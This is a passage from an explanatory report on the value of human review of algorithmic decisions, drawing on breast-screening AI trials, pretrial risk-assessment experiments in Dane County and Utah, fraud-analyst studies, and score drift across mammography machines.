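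R is how much the difference varies between reviewers, C is how much it varies between cases, and E is the remaining variation. Adding cases shrinks the C and E terms but leaves R/J unchanged. An analysis that omits R/J gives a narrower confidence interval, but that interval applies only to the reviewers who took part.

If the same reviewers work in both conditions, as they did in MASAI, differences in their general skill mostly cancel out, but differences in how they respond to the software do not. The method also assumes that the reviewers resemble a random sample, but colleagues in one department share training, habits and a boss. If the standard deviation between departments is 0.05, a trial of 16 radiologists in one department has a standard error of at least 0.056 instead of 0.025. A trial of 16 radiologists from 16 hospitals would be much more informative.

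A large number of readings can come from only a few people, as in a study at Strasbourg University Hospital. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists check mammograms that either software or another radiologist had already read. The 1,760 double readings are enough to estimate all four reviewer probabilities.

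| What the second reader did | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Caught a cancer the first reader missed | 20 of 52 | 38% |
| Cancelled a false alarm | 193 of 394 | 49% |
| Overturned a correct flag | 13 of 316 | 4% |
| Overturned a correct clearance | 55 of 998 | 6% |

All four radiologists read the same 220 women, so the 52 misses include some cancers more than once. The counts also combine human and software first readings, and over a third of the women had cancer. The study's most interesting finding is that second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right answer after a wrong reading by the software as after an equally wrong one by a colleague. The main analysis accounted for repeated readings of the same patient, and further analyses accounted for differences between the second readers. But four people are too few to show how much radiologists in general vary in how they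 respond to software and colleagues, and a fifth radiologist might well trust software more than colleagues.

### How much do reviewers differ in practice?

The best data on how often reviewers ordinarily disagree come from breast screening in England, where two readers assess each woman's mammograms. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, analyzed the independent decisions of 192 readers on 401,682 women screened between 2012 and 2014. The two readers agreed on 93.6% of women at a first screen and 97.2% at later ones, when earlier images were available for comparison.

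Those percentages are high mainly because most mammograms are plainly normal. When at least one reader wanted to recall a woman, both did only 48% of the time at first screens and 46% at later ones. Readers also disagreed more often when the woman had cancer. At later screens, when the first reader did not recall a woman who turned out to have cancer, the second reader did in 338 of 2,802 cases (12%). This is a rough human counterpart to the catch rate. It probably understates the second readers' skill, because Quinn and colleagues included cancers found only at the next screen, about three years later, and many of those may not have been visible at the time.

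The parent trial required its readers to interpret at least 5,000 mammograms a year, so inexperience is not an obvious explanation for their disagreement. Some readers recalled 4% or fewer of the women at later screens, and others recalled 7% or more. Two readers with high recall rates disagreed more than any other pairing, because they tended to recall different extra women. Replacing one high-recall reader with another could therefore change which healthy women a site sends for tests, even if its total recall rate stayed the same.

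Judges vary even more in how often they accept a risk tool's recommendation to release someone before trial. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that 15% of judges accepted it less than 40% of the time and 22% accepted it more than 70% of the time. If acceptance rates follow a bell curve, this implies a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. An estimate would then have a standard error of at least 8 points if it came from four such judges, and at least 17 if it came from one.

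### A trial with one judge

The pretrial experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, is almost exactly that last case. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that dozens of American jurisdictions use. The foundation Arnold Ventures funded its development. The tool uses a person's age, current charge and criminal history, but not race or gender. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. Separate local rules convert the scores into a release recommendation.

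In Dane County, the judge at a person's first hearing could release them on a signed promise or require cash bail, which keeps them in jail unless they deposit money with the court. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe the trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. The judge received a printout with the scores and the recommendation for even-numbered cases and decided without it for odd-numbered ones. Assignment ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019.

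The research papers refer to "the judge", and *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) states that only one judge took part. But the county's interim report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), says that one court commissioner, Jason Hanson, conducted "the overwhelming majority" of the hearings.

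Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed 1,891 cases from the trial's first year. The judge agreed with the tool's recommendation in 75.5% of cases with the printout and 69.9% without it. The judge's error rate did not improve. An error means requiring cash bail from someone who would have attended court and committed no crime if released, or releasing someone who then missed court or committed a crime.

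The trial had no automated-only arm, because a judge decided every case. Ben-Michael and colleagues could still put bounds on how the tool would have performed alone. The judge decided 943 of the cases without the printout. In 195 of those, the tool recommended cash bail but the judge released the person, so later records show who offended. In another 89, the tool recommended release but the judge required bail, so nobody can know how those people would have behaved if released.

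Suppose police later arrested 10% of the 195 for a violent crime. The tool would have been right about 20 of them and wrong about 175, while the judge would have been wrong about 20 and right about 175. Even if the tool was right and the judge wrong about all 89 of the others, the tool would have made 66 more errors than the judge overall (175 − 20 − 89). The researchers' calculation is more refined, but it also assumes the best and the worst about the people whose behavior is unknown.

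They found that the tool alone would have required cash bail unnecessarily much more often than the judge did. Its total error rate was also clearly higher for violent crime, but the evidence was weaker for the other outcomes. Whether the judge or the tool is preferable depends on how a county weighs unnecessary bail orders against wrongful releases. For violent crime, the judge did better if an unnecessary bail order counts at least 35% as much as a wrongful release. For missed court dates, it has to count at least 1.63 times as much. Human review therefore had a positive value in this courtroom under many reasonable weightings, and the data did not favor the tool alone under any of the weightings tested.

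The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), covers the whole trial. According to its summary, the printout shifted decisions modestly toward the tool's recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, for example, the share released without cash bail fell from 58% to 45%. The printout did not significantly change the share of people who committed a new offense (28% in the printout group and 27% in the other), time in jail or missed court dates.

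### What could another county learn from Dane?

Some of the trial's lessons concern the tool and the people arrested, and may hold elsewhere. Danser and colleagues offer two likely explanations for the lack of effect. First, the tool separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly in Dane County. Second, they estimate that bail would change the behavior of only about 5% of those arrested, so better bail decisions could not have prevented much crime. Another county could use its own court records to check whether the first explanation applies there, without running a trial.

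The judge's contribution is much harder to transfer. Hanson told the researchers that he looked mainly at the court-appearance score, pending cases and the new-crime score. He paid little attention to the violence flag, which seemed too coarse, or to the release recommendation, which he suspected was not based on evidence. A judge who trusted the recommendation might have changed many more decisions, for better or worse. The trial's confidence intervals do not account for such differences between judges, and even the full 30 months of data could not capture them, because almost all of the data come from Hanson.

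*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) allows a direct comparison. It reports a trial of the same tool in four Utah counties, where judges decided 9,855 first-arrest cases with or without the tool. The table combines these counts with those of Ben-Michael and colleagues.

| Share of all cases | Dane, without tool | Dane, with tool | Utah, without tool | Utah, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
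| Tool recommended release | 63.5% | 64.7% | 66.0% | 64.1% |
| Judge released | 74.8% | 74.4% | 18.3% | 23.6% |
| Judge agreed with tool | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |
| Judge stricter than tool | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Judge more lenient than tool | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |

The tool recommended release for about two-thirds of people in both places. The Dane judge released about three-quarters of the people who came to court, while the Utah judges released about one in five. Following the tool automatically would have meant jail or bail for more people in Dane and for far fewer in Utah. A Utah official who read only the Dane result might conclude that removing judges leads to needless bail orders, when it would probably reduce bail orders in Utah.

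The judges may not account for the whole difference. Utah judges worked from paper files, without a hearing or lawyers, and the two states have different laws and local rules. The people arrested may also differ. These counts also don't show which judges made better decisions, because people who had to post bail might have behaved differently if the judge had released them. Even so, seeing the tool's output raised agreement by about 6 percentage points in both places, which suggests that the tool's influence on judges may vary less than the decisions they would make without it.

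The study by Anwar and colleagues supports the idea that strict and lenient overrides differ in value. Judges who often accepted release recommendations released more than three times as many people as judges who rarely did, yet the defendants who came before them were no more likely to reoffend. Where judges mostly override a tool to detain more people, review may do little for public safety. In Dane, most overrides were lenient, and they prevented unnecessary bail orders.

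Other evidence on the same tool is less useful for isolating the judge's role. *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (Redcross, Henderson and colleagues, 2019) covers Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. According to Arnold Ventures' *Pretrial reform in Mecklenburg County leads to increased pretrial release*, the county used less money bail and released more people, with no rise in missed court dates or new crime. The county trained its judges and changed related policies at the same time, so the result reflects all of these changes together. The Harvard group behind the Dane trial also arranged randomized trials in Polk and Linn counties in Iowa, where courts adopted the tool in 2018. In 2024 Danser and colleagues were still investigating whether their two explanations hold in the group's other counties.

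Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider research on risk tools in courts and found at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They identify a substantial gap in research on how judges' responses to advice vary. This research therefore gives a county little basis for predicting its own judges' behavior.

### Does experience predict whose review is worth having?

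If experience predicted how well people review an algorithm's decisions, a site could adjust a trial's result by comparing its staff's experience with that of the trial's reviewers. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) tested a related idea with 140 radiologists, who read chest X-rays with and without AI. The effect of AI varied widely between radiologists, but years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and previous use of AI did not reliably predict it. Radiologists who performed worse without AI did not consistently gain more from it either. The effect depended heavily on whether the AI was right about the case.

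In an online experiment by Groh and colleagues (2024), 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. Without AI, the dermatologists were right 38% of the time and the primary care doctors 19%. AI support improved both groups' accuracy by more than a third, but among the primary care doctors it also widened the gap in accuracy between light and dark skin. Two pools of doctors could therefore show similar average gains from the same software and still differ in which patients benefit.

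Both studies measured how much the AI helps the doctor. People deciding whether a program should keep review need to know how much the doctor adds to the AI, which can be quite different. Suppose an algorithm alone is right about 85% of difficult cases. With its help, a novice improves from 70% to 85%, and a specialist from 84% to 88%. The AI helps the novice by 15 points and the specialist by only 4, but the novice's review adds nothing to the algorithm's accuracy, while the specialist's adds 3 points. Inexperienced readers may therefore show large benefits in a trial even though their review adds the least.

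Experience could also improve some of the four reviewer probabilities and worsen others. An expert may catch more of the cancers the software misses, but also overrule the software more confidently when it is right. In the Strasbourg study, the four second readers had between 3 and 18 years of experience, and two had never used the software professionally. Four readers are too few to separate the effect of years in the job from that of knowing the software, or either from personality.

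Findings from courts are similar. Anwar and colleagues found that a judge's age, previous occupation and area help to predict how often the judge follows the tool, but half of the variation was not explained by anything they observed about the judge. Matching a site's reviewers to a trial's on age and experience will therefore probably leave much of the difference between them. The site would learn more by measuring what its own reviewers do with a set of known cases, provided the set allows for how reviewers respond to prevalence.

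### How reviewers change with use

The way a person reviews can also change over time. Someone who starts by checking an algorithm carefully may check less after finding that it is usually right, and someone who grows tired of false alarms may ignore the true ones too. Both changes make review less valuable. Reviewers may also gradually learn which kinds of cases the algorithm gets wrong, which makes their review more valuable.

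*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, July 2026) defines four effects that separate the changes repeated use of a tool causes in reviewers from the effect of having the tool. In a hypothetical group one year after a tool arrives, reviewers who have never used it make 20 errors per 1,000 cases. Those who see its output for the first time that day make 17, and those who have used it all year make 19. Reviewers who have used it all year and lose it that day make 22.

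| Effect | Comparison | Change in errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Used it all year, against never used it | 19 − 20 = −1 |
| Immediate | First use today, against never used it | 17 − 20 = −3 |
| Habituation | Used it all year, against first use today | 19 − 17 = +2 |
| Skilling | Used it all year and lost it today, against never used it | 22 − 20 = +2 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. In this example, the tool helps at first, then loses most of its benefit as people get used to it. The skilling effect shows that they have also become worse at working without the tool. The skilling effect could instead be negative if the tool had taught them something.

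A trial that lasted a few weeks would mostly measure the immediate effect and show three fewer errors. A site whose staff have used the tool for a year should expect one fewer. Habituation also reduces the value of review. If the algorithm alone makes 24 errors per 1,000 cases, review by new users prevents 7 and review by habituated users prevents 5. If the habituated users eventually accepted everything the algorithm suggested, review would prevent none, even though the short trial had shown a clear benefit.

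MASAI's radiologists found more additional cancers as the trial went on, so a shorter trial might instead have underestimated the benefit of AI support. An experienced site has no general rule for adjusting a short trial's result, because it does not know in advance whether its reviewers will become more careless or more skilled.

When a trial assigns individual cases at random, as the Dane trial did, the same reviewer alternates between having the tool and not having it, so experience from one group affects decisions in the other. In the example above, a researcher who compared habituated reviewers with the tool (19 errors) to the same people without it (22) would report that the tool prevented 3 errors, when adopting it had prevented only 1. MASAI's radiologists also read for both groups. The trial overstated the benefit if AI support made them less careful when they read without it, and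 understated the benefit if they learned from the software's marks.

Something similar may have happened in Dane. Hanson told the researchers that, as he got to know the tool, he felt increasingly able to guess the scores he was not shown. Accurate guesses would make the two groups more alike and hide part of the tool's effect. A statistical test of the Dane data found no sign that one case's assignment affected later decisions, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test's developers acknowledged it might have been too weak to detect such an effect.

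Raji and Liu give another reason why a tool's effect in a partial trial may differ from its effect in full use. They model a judge who follows the tool only after seeing it in a large enough share of cases, since people like to decide all their cases in the same way. If this judge needs to see the tool in 60% of cases, a trial that provides it in half will find no effect, while full adoption will change many decisions. In their other models, the judge follows the tool less after seeing too many high-risk predictions or too many mistakes. They simulated such judges with the Dane data to show how large the problem could be, but the data cover only one real judge, so they can't establish which model is correct.

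Wang and Baiocchi propose randomizing the reviewers instead of the cases. Some reviewers always have the tool, some never have it, and others start or stop using it on different dates. On any given day, researchers can compare new users with long-standing ones, and people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it. The estimate is less precise because the design divides the reviewers among many groups. Reviewers are also usually scarce, and a hospital with four radiologists could not run the trial alone.

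Few trials have tried to account for these changes. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithm assistance and found that 51 (18.6%) dealt with how people adapt. For the rest, a reader can at least check how long the reviewers had used the tool and whether the results changed during the trial. These checks don't cover people who join a program later and train with the software from their first day. They have no habits of working without it, so a trial of radiologists who learned their work without AI is weak evidence of how well these newcomers would catch its mistakes.

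## How much does the result depend on the workflow around the reviewer?

A radiologist may be the only person who checks a mammogram, one of two, or a member of a panel that sees only disputed cases. All three jobs are called human review, but they differ in value, and a trial of one is a poor guide to the others.

### Removing the second reader or the only reader

Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 screening examinations in the south of the Netherlands. Two radiologists read each examination without seeing each other's opinion, and either could recall the woman. The first readers found 616 cancers and the second readers found another 82. The program would have missed 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women without the second reader, and 7.0 with no reading at all.

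The second readers also faced harder cases. Doctors diagnosed 866 cancers among these women over two years, and the first readers had found 71% of them. The second readers, who came from the same team of 13, found only 33% of the remaining 250, presumably because cancers that one radiologist misses tend to be hard for others too. A catch rate from a trial in which the reviewer read after both an algorithm and another radiologist will therefore probably understate what a sole reviewer would catch. Coolen and colleagues add that radiologists might read differently without a colleague to catch what they miss.

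In England, a third reader or a panel settles disagreements between the two readers, a step called arbitration. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) analyzed data from 1.12 million women at 43 English centers.

| | Netherlands (either reader can recall) | England (with arbitration) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the first reader found, per 1,000 | 6.2 | 7.8 |
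| Cancers the whole process found, per 1,000 | 7.0 | 8.6 |
| Women the first reader wanted to recall | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Women the program recalled | 3.6% | 4.1% |

The second reader and any arbitration found 0.8 more cancers per 1,000 women in both the Netherlands and England. But they raised recalls by about a fifth in the Netherlands and lowered them by about a fifth in England, so dropping these steps might reduce Dutch recalls and increase English ones. English first readers may recall women more readily because they expect a panel to cancel their false alarms. If so, they would recall fewer women when working alone.

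### What can each reader see?

Some English centers hide the first reader's opinion from the second. Cooper and colleagues found that when the first reader wanted to recall a woman at her first screen, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that opinion and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader had cleared the woman, hiding the opinion made no difference. At many centers, a recall on which both readers agree skips arbitration, so extra agreement leads to more false alarms. Centers recalled 4.16% of women when the second reader could see the first opinion and 3.96% when it was hidden, but the cancers they found did not clearly differ.

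Part of that gap must have another cause, because first readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader could not see the first opinion. First readers had no earlier opinion to see under either method. Still, the pattern held at six centers that used both methods. Without arbitration, the effect on recalls can reverse. Coolen and colleagues cite an earlier Dutch comparison in which hiding the first opinion raised both detection and recalls.

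Screening programs also choose when to show radiologists the software's findings. Radiologists in MASAI saw them while reading. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read without them, and every examination with the top risk score went to a consensus meeting where they could see the software's findings. Showing the findings early can help a reader notice a cancer, but one false mark can mislead both readers. Showing them later keeps the readers' opinions independent but gives the consensus panel more work.

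### The Córdoba trial and its recall rule

The Spanish trial AITIC changed two parts of the workflow at once. Radiologists did not read examinations that the AI software had cleared, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Between March 2022 and January 2024, the trial put 31,301 women's examinations through both this strategy and standard double reading.

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports that workload fell by 63.6% and cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, but recalls rose by 14.8% (95% confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%), too much to pass the non-inferiority test. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, gives the recall rates as 4.8% and 5.5% but wrongly reports that they met the non-inferiority criterion.

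Leaving examinations unread cannot find extra cancers, so the gain must come from the AI support that radiologists had on the remaining third. That gain may hide a loss among the unread examinations. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from the software's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, reports that the AI strategy missed 11 cancers and the standard strategy missed 54. If all 11 were among the unread examinations, removing review meant missing about 0.35 cancers per 1,000 women. These counts may be incomplete, though, since they imply a net gain of 43 cancers and the published detection rates imply about 31. A program could also give its radiologists AI support and still have them read everything, which might find more cancers than either strategy.

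The results also depended on the type of image. In digital mammography, which takes flat X-ray images, cancer detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recalls by 1.3 percentage points. In tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image from X-rays taken at several angles, detection and recalls stayed stable while workload fell by 65.5%. A site that uses tomosynthesis might therefore expect to save time without finding more cancers.

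An earlier study of the same program conflicts with AITIC's results by image type. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023) compared women screened during a year of AI-supported double reading with matched women from the year before. Detection rose from 5.8 to 9.6 per 1,000 with tomosynthesis and from 5.7 to 8.1 with digital mammography. The comparison year began in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and the two groups contained different women. AITIC's paired design is stronger, but the conflict is a reason for caution about its results by image type.

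Elías-Cabot and colleagues also report that Córdoba's program had no arbitration and recalled a woman if either reader wanted to. Their study ended in the month AITIC began, so the trial probably used the same rule. If so, a woman was recalled whenever even one reader accepted a false mark.

Arbitration could have made the increase in recalls smaller or larger. Suppose both readers agree on 20 recalls per 1,000 women and disagree about another 28, for the standard strategy's total of 48. With AI, the total rises to 55, or by 15%. If the 7 extra recalls are all disputed, and a panel upholds 40% of disputed cases, recalls after arbitration rise from 31.2 to 34.0, or by 9%. But the readers see the same marks and may agree on all 7. A panel that considers only disagreements wouldn't review those cases, and recalls would rise from 31.2 to 38.2, or by 22%. A site with arbitration therefore needs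 to know how often the readers in Córdoba agreed before it can predict its own recalls.

A panel would also change the cancer counts. ScreenPoint Medical reports that 10 of the 11 cancers that the AI strategy missed were spotted by only one of the two standard readers. A panel might have dismissed some of those, which would make the AI strategy look better. It might also have dismissed some of the extra cancers that readers found with AI.

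A correct recall is useful only if the clinic can see the woman. Suppose a program screens 50,000 women a year and has 2,400 assessment appointments, enough for a recall rate of 4.8%. With AITIC's figures, the AI strategy would raise the number of women recalled from 2,400 to 2,750, and the number of those with cancer from 315 to 365. If the clinic cannot add appointments and drops 350 women at random, it misses about 46 cancers, nearly all of the gain. Radiologists would miss fewer by dropping the least suspicious findings first. Some English centers already send agreed recalls to arbitration to hold down their recall rates, according to Cooper and colleagues.

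### What do panels do with the algorithm's findings?

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested arbitration with real panels instead of assuming what they would decide. They took past mammograms from two London centers, covering 45,602 women after exclusions, and replaced the second reader's opinion with that of Google's software. Working in pairs, 22 readers then arbitrated 8,732 cases, some from the original pairs of human readers and some from a human reader paired with the AI. The 39-month follow-up included interval cancers and cancers found at the next screen, so sensitivity was low in both groups.

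| | Two readers, before arbitration | Two readers, after | Reader and AI, before arbitration | Reader and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all cancers | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Sensitivity, interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Sensitivity, next-screen cancers | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Before arbitration, a reader with AI flagged more than twice as many of the interval and next-screen cancers as two readers did. The arbitration panels dismissed most of these, and the final AI workflow was non-inferior but no better at finding cancers early. A study that stopped before arbitration would have greatly overestimated how many early diagnoses the full workflow produced.

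The panels overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer, including 80 whose cancers were found only between screens or at the next one. They had good reason in some cases. Experts had marked the cancer's location for 84 of the women, and in 36 of those the AI had pointed only to the wrong place. The panels also overruled 2,307 of the AI's false alarms, about 25 for each cancer they dismissed, or 48 for each dismissed cancer that the AI had located. A program that would accept 100 needless recalls to find one more cancer early might want its panels to overrule the AI less often.

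The centers also differed in what triggered arbitration. The first center arbitrated only disagreements, while the second arbitrated every recall, even when both readers agreed. Replacing the second reader with AI raised the number of arbitrations by 142% at the first center (from 891 to 2,158) and by 22% at the second (from 2,558 to 3,125). Recalls fell from 4.3% to 3.7% of women at the first center and barely changed at the second. A likely explanation is that two human readers raise the same false alarms more often than a human reader and the AI do. At the first center, false alarms shared by both readers had skipped arbitration, and with AI more of them reached a panel. The second center's panels were already checking them.

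More arbitration uses up some of the time that AI saves. Warren and colleagues estimate that reading time fell by 36% at the first center and 44% at the second, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. Under the same assumption, their counts of readings and arbitrations give a reduction of about a third at both centers. The reduction is about a fifth to a quarter if an arbitration takes ten times as long as an ordinary reading.

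### Seventeen workflows at one center

Most trials can compare only two or three workflows. The GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), compared 17 in Aberdeen, Scotland. It included 10,889 women screened there in 2023. Two people read every examination without AI, and a third settled disagreements. If the readers decided against recall but the software flagged the examination, two or three senior readers reviewed it again with the software's marks visible.

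This extra reading was part of live screening and affected patients. The senior readers reviewed 1,345 examinations, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that routine screening had found. Four of the 11 had already been through routine arbitration. The senior readers had instructions to recall even subtle changes that might be cancer, yet they dismissed 96% of the examinations they reviewed.

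The team used the recorded opinions to simulate the other workflows. In one type, the AI replaced the second reader only when it and the first reader both cleared the woman. In another, it also replaced the second reader when both flagged her for recall. The team tested each type at several operating points, which are the score thresholds above which the software flags a case. The table compares five of the workflows with routine double reading, counting one senior reader for each extra review.

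| Workflow | Cancers found | Recalls | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra reading of AI-flagged cases (live) | +11 | +11.3% | +6% |
| Extra reading with a stricter threshold | +10 | +9.3% | +4% |
| AI replaces second reader when both clear | No change | −12.2% | −37% |
| AI replaces second reader when both agree, stricter threshold | −1 | −5.8% | −44% |
| AI replaces second reader when both clear, plus live extra reading | +11 | −0.8% | −31% |

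In the third workflow, recalls fell because no one else checked a woman once both the first reader and the AI had cleared her. In Aberdeen, the alarms this removed were all false, but the data included only 106 cancers, so the result is consistent with missing up to about 3% of cancers.

The team's main choice, the last workflow in the table, saves 31% of readings, but this drops to 25% if two people conduct each extra review and to 19% if three do. A site that needs to save at least 20% of its readings could therefore use panels of two but not three. Panel size also affects the choice of threshold. The more sensitive threshold for extra reading found one more cancer than the stricter one and required 449 more reviews. With three people on each panel, that is 1,347 readings for one cancer. Counting readings overstates the burden somewhat, since 63% of the extra reviews took no more than 30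 seconds.

The simulations assume that readers would decide as they did in routine screening. A first reader who knew that the AI might be the only other check could become more careful or more relaxed. The center also did not yet have data on interval cancers, so the comparison leaves out the cancers that every workflow missed. GEMINI is good evidence that one center's best workflow depends on its arbitration, but its ranking of workflows may not hold at a center with different rules, such as the London center that arbitrated every recall.

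### A fraud experiment with a different answer

Two experiments on payment fraud show how much an artificial workflow can distort a result. Both involved the same three professional analysts at a large online retailer. A model gives each order a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. The retailer automatically accepts orders below 500 and rejects those above 617, and analysts decide most of those in between.

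Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested whether analysts decide better when they can see the score, or the score with an explanation of which details raised or lowered it. Half of the orders were fraudulent, and analysts could only accept or decline. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated the test with the actual fraud rate of 15% and let analysts pass doubtful orders to a senior colleague, as they do at work. They also measured the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions, assuming that accepting a fraudulent order costs the retailer three times its price and declining an honest one costs 0.8 times its price.

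| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Seconds per order, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details | 62% | 77% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Details and score | 51% | 82% | 8.9% | 51 |
| Details, score and explanation | 57–60% | 81–83% | 9.7–11.6% | 58–67 |

In the 2021 study, the score seemed to make analysts less accurate, and explanations seemed to restore some of the lost accuracy. In the 2022 study, the score made analysts faster and more accurate, and explanations only slowed them down. None of the differences in revenue was statistically significant, because the score mainly prevented analysts from declining honest orders, which is the cheaper mistake. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several features at once, so we cannot tell from the results which change mattered most. Both teams also introduced the score and the explanations in a fixed order, so the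 effect of each tool cannot be separated from the effect of practice.

The measure also affects whether the retailer should keep its analysts. If it accepted every order in a group with 15% fraud, it would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were with any of the tools, so by accuracy their review makes decisions worse. But Amarasinghe and colleagues count an honest order as worth four times its price, to allow for the customer's future purchases. By that measure, if honest and fraudulent orders cost the same on average, accepting everything would lose about 13% of possible revenue, compared with 9% to 12% when analysts decide. The analysts therefore prevent some loss, although the retailer would still have to compare that saving with their pay.

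## Does the result still hold after the algorithm is updated or its threshold moves?

The Aberdeen team could compare thresholds because it had its own recent mammograms to test them on. A screening program that copies another site's threshold, or keeps its own old one, assumes that a given score still means the same thing. That assumption failed at two London screening services, although the software was the same.

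In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a companion to the arbitration study by Warren and colleagues, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography software. They set a threshold for each of two services using mammograms from 2016. In late 2023 they began silent running, in which the software recorded its output for live cases but nobody saw it or acted on it. After about two weeks, the software was flagging two to three times as many women as the first human readers wanted to recall, so the team raised both thresholds.

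| Share of women recalled | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader, same weeks | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, new threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First human reader, same weeks | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The team wanted the AI to recall at most 2 percentage points more women than the first reader and to cause less than 2.5 times the usual number of arbitrations. The new threshold met the recall target at the first service but missed it by more than 3 points at the second.

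The software separated women with cancer from healthy women equally well on the old and new images, with an area under the curve of 0.98 on both. The scores had risen while their order stayed much the same, so more women scored above the unchanged threshold. Kelly and colleagues suspect that newer X-ray machines partly caused the rise. In their older data, the software recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one from the same company. They also note that the human readers had become less likely to recall women and that the mix of cases had changed, but they could not say how much each change contributed.

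Such differences between machines are common. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covers 498 systems, most of those in the UK program, and reports a range of image-processing versions, processing settings and radiation doses. The audit did not run AI on the images, so it does not show how many of these differences would change an AI score.

Scores can also be too low. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran another company's software on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three types of machine. At the same threshold, the software flagged 23.5% of examinations from the Siemens machine but only 5.0% from the Philips machine. On the Philips machine, 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found scored below the threshold, compared with 4 of 82 on the other two machines.

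Setting a separate threshold for each machine helped, but the software still failed to flag 8 of the 33 cancers on the Philips machine. It may miss more on new data, because the team chose the thresholds on the same data it used to test them. According to an executive at the software company, most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Blum and colleagues conclude that some machines may have to be used without AI.

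### What a shift in scores does to review value

The earlier example of an algorithm with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity shows how such a shift changes the value of review. The table assumes that prevalence is 6 per 1,000 and that the reviewer's four probabilities stay the same. Its middle column shows the trial, and the other columns show cases where the scores have moved but the threshold has not.

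| Per 1,000 people | Scores too low | As in the trial | Scores too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's sensitivity | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| Algorithm's specificity | 98% | 95% | 88% |
| People flagged | 25 | 55 | 125 |
| Net gain in true cases from review | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Net false alarms cancelled by review | 2 | 20 | 63 |

When scores are too high, as in London, the reviewer has many more false alarms to cancel and fewer missed cases to catch. If every error counts equally, review then looks three times as valuable, but it finds about a third as many extra cases. When scores are too low, as on the Philips machine, review mainly finds missed cases, and a program that had already removed review would do the most harm.

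Reviewers would probably behave differently too. They may dismiss flags more readily if they have to check 125 per 1,000 people instead of 55. If they then overturned 4% of correct flags instead of 2%, they would lose slightly more true cases than they found.

The silent run in London was too short to measure a change in sensitivity well. It included only 73 cancers found at screening, and Kelly and colleagues had no follow-up to identify later ones. They used the recall rate as a substitute, but even that varied considerably from week to week. A flag rate can also rise because disease has become more common, in which case raising the threshold to restore the old rate would cause more missed cases.

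### What counts as a new version?

*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026), a paper on AI systems that analyze research data, defines a version as a fixed configuration of everything that turns data into a decision. Changing a threshold creates a new version, and so does a provider's update to a model that keeps its name. By this definition, the London services had a new version once the team reset the thresholds, even though Google had not retrained anything.

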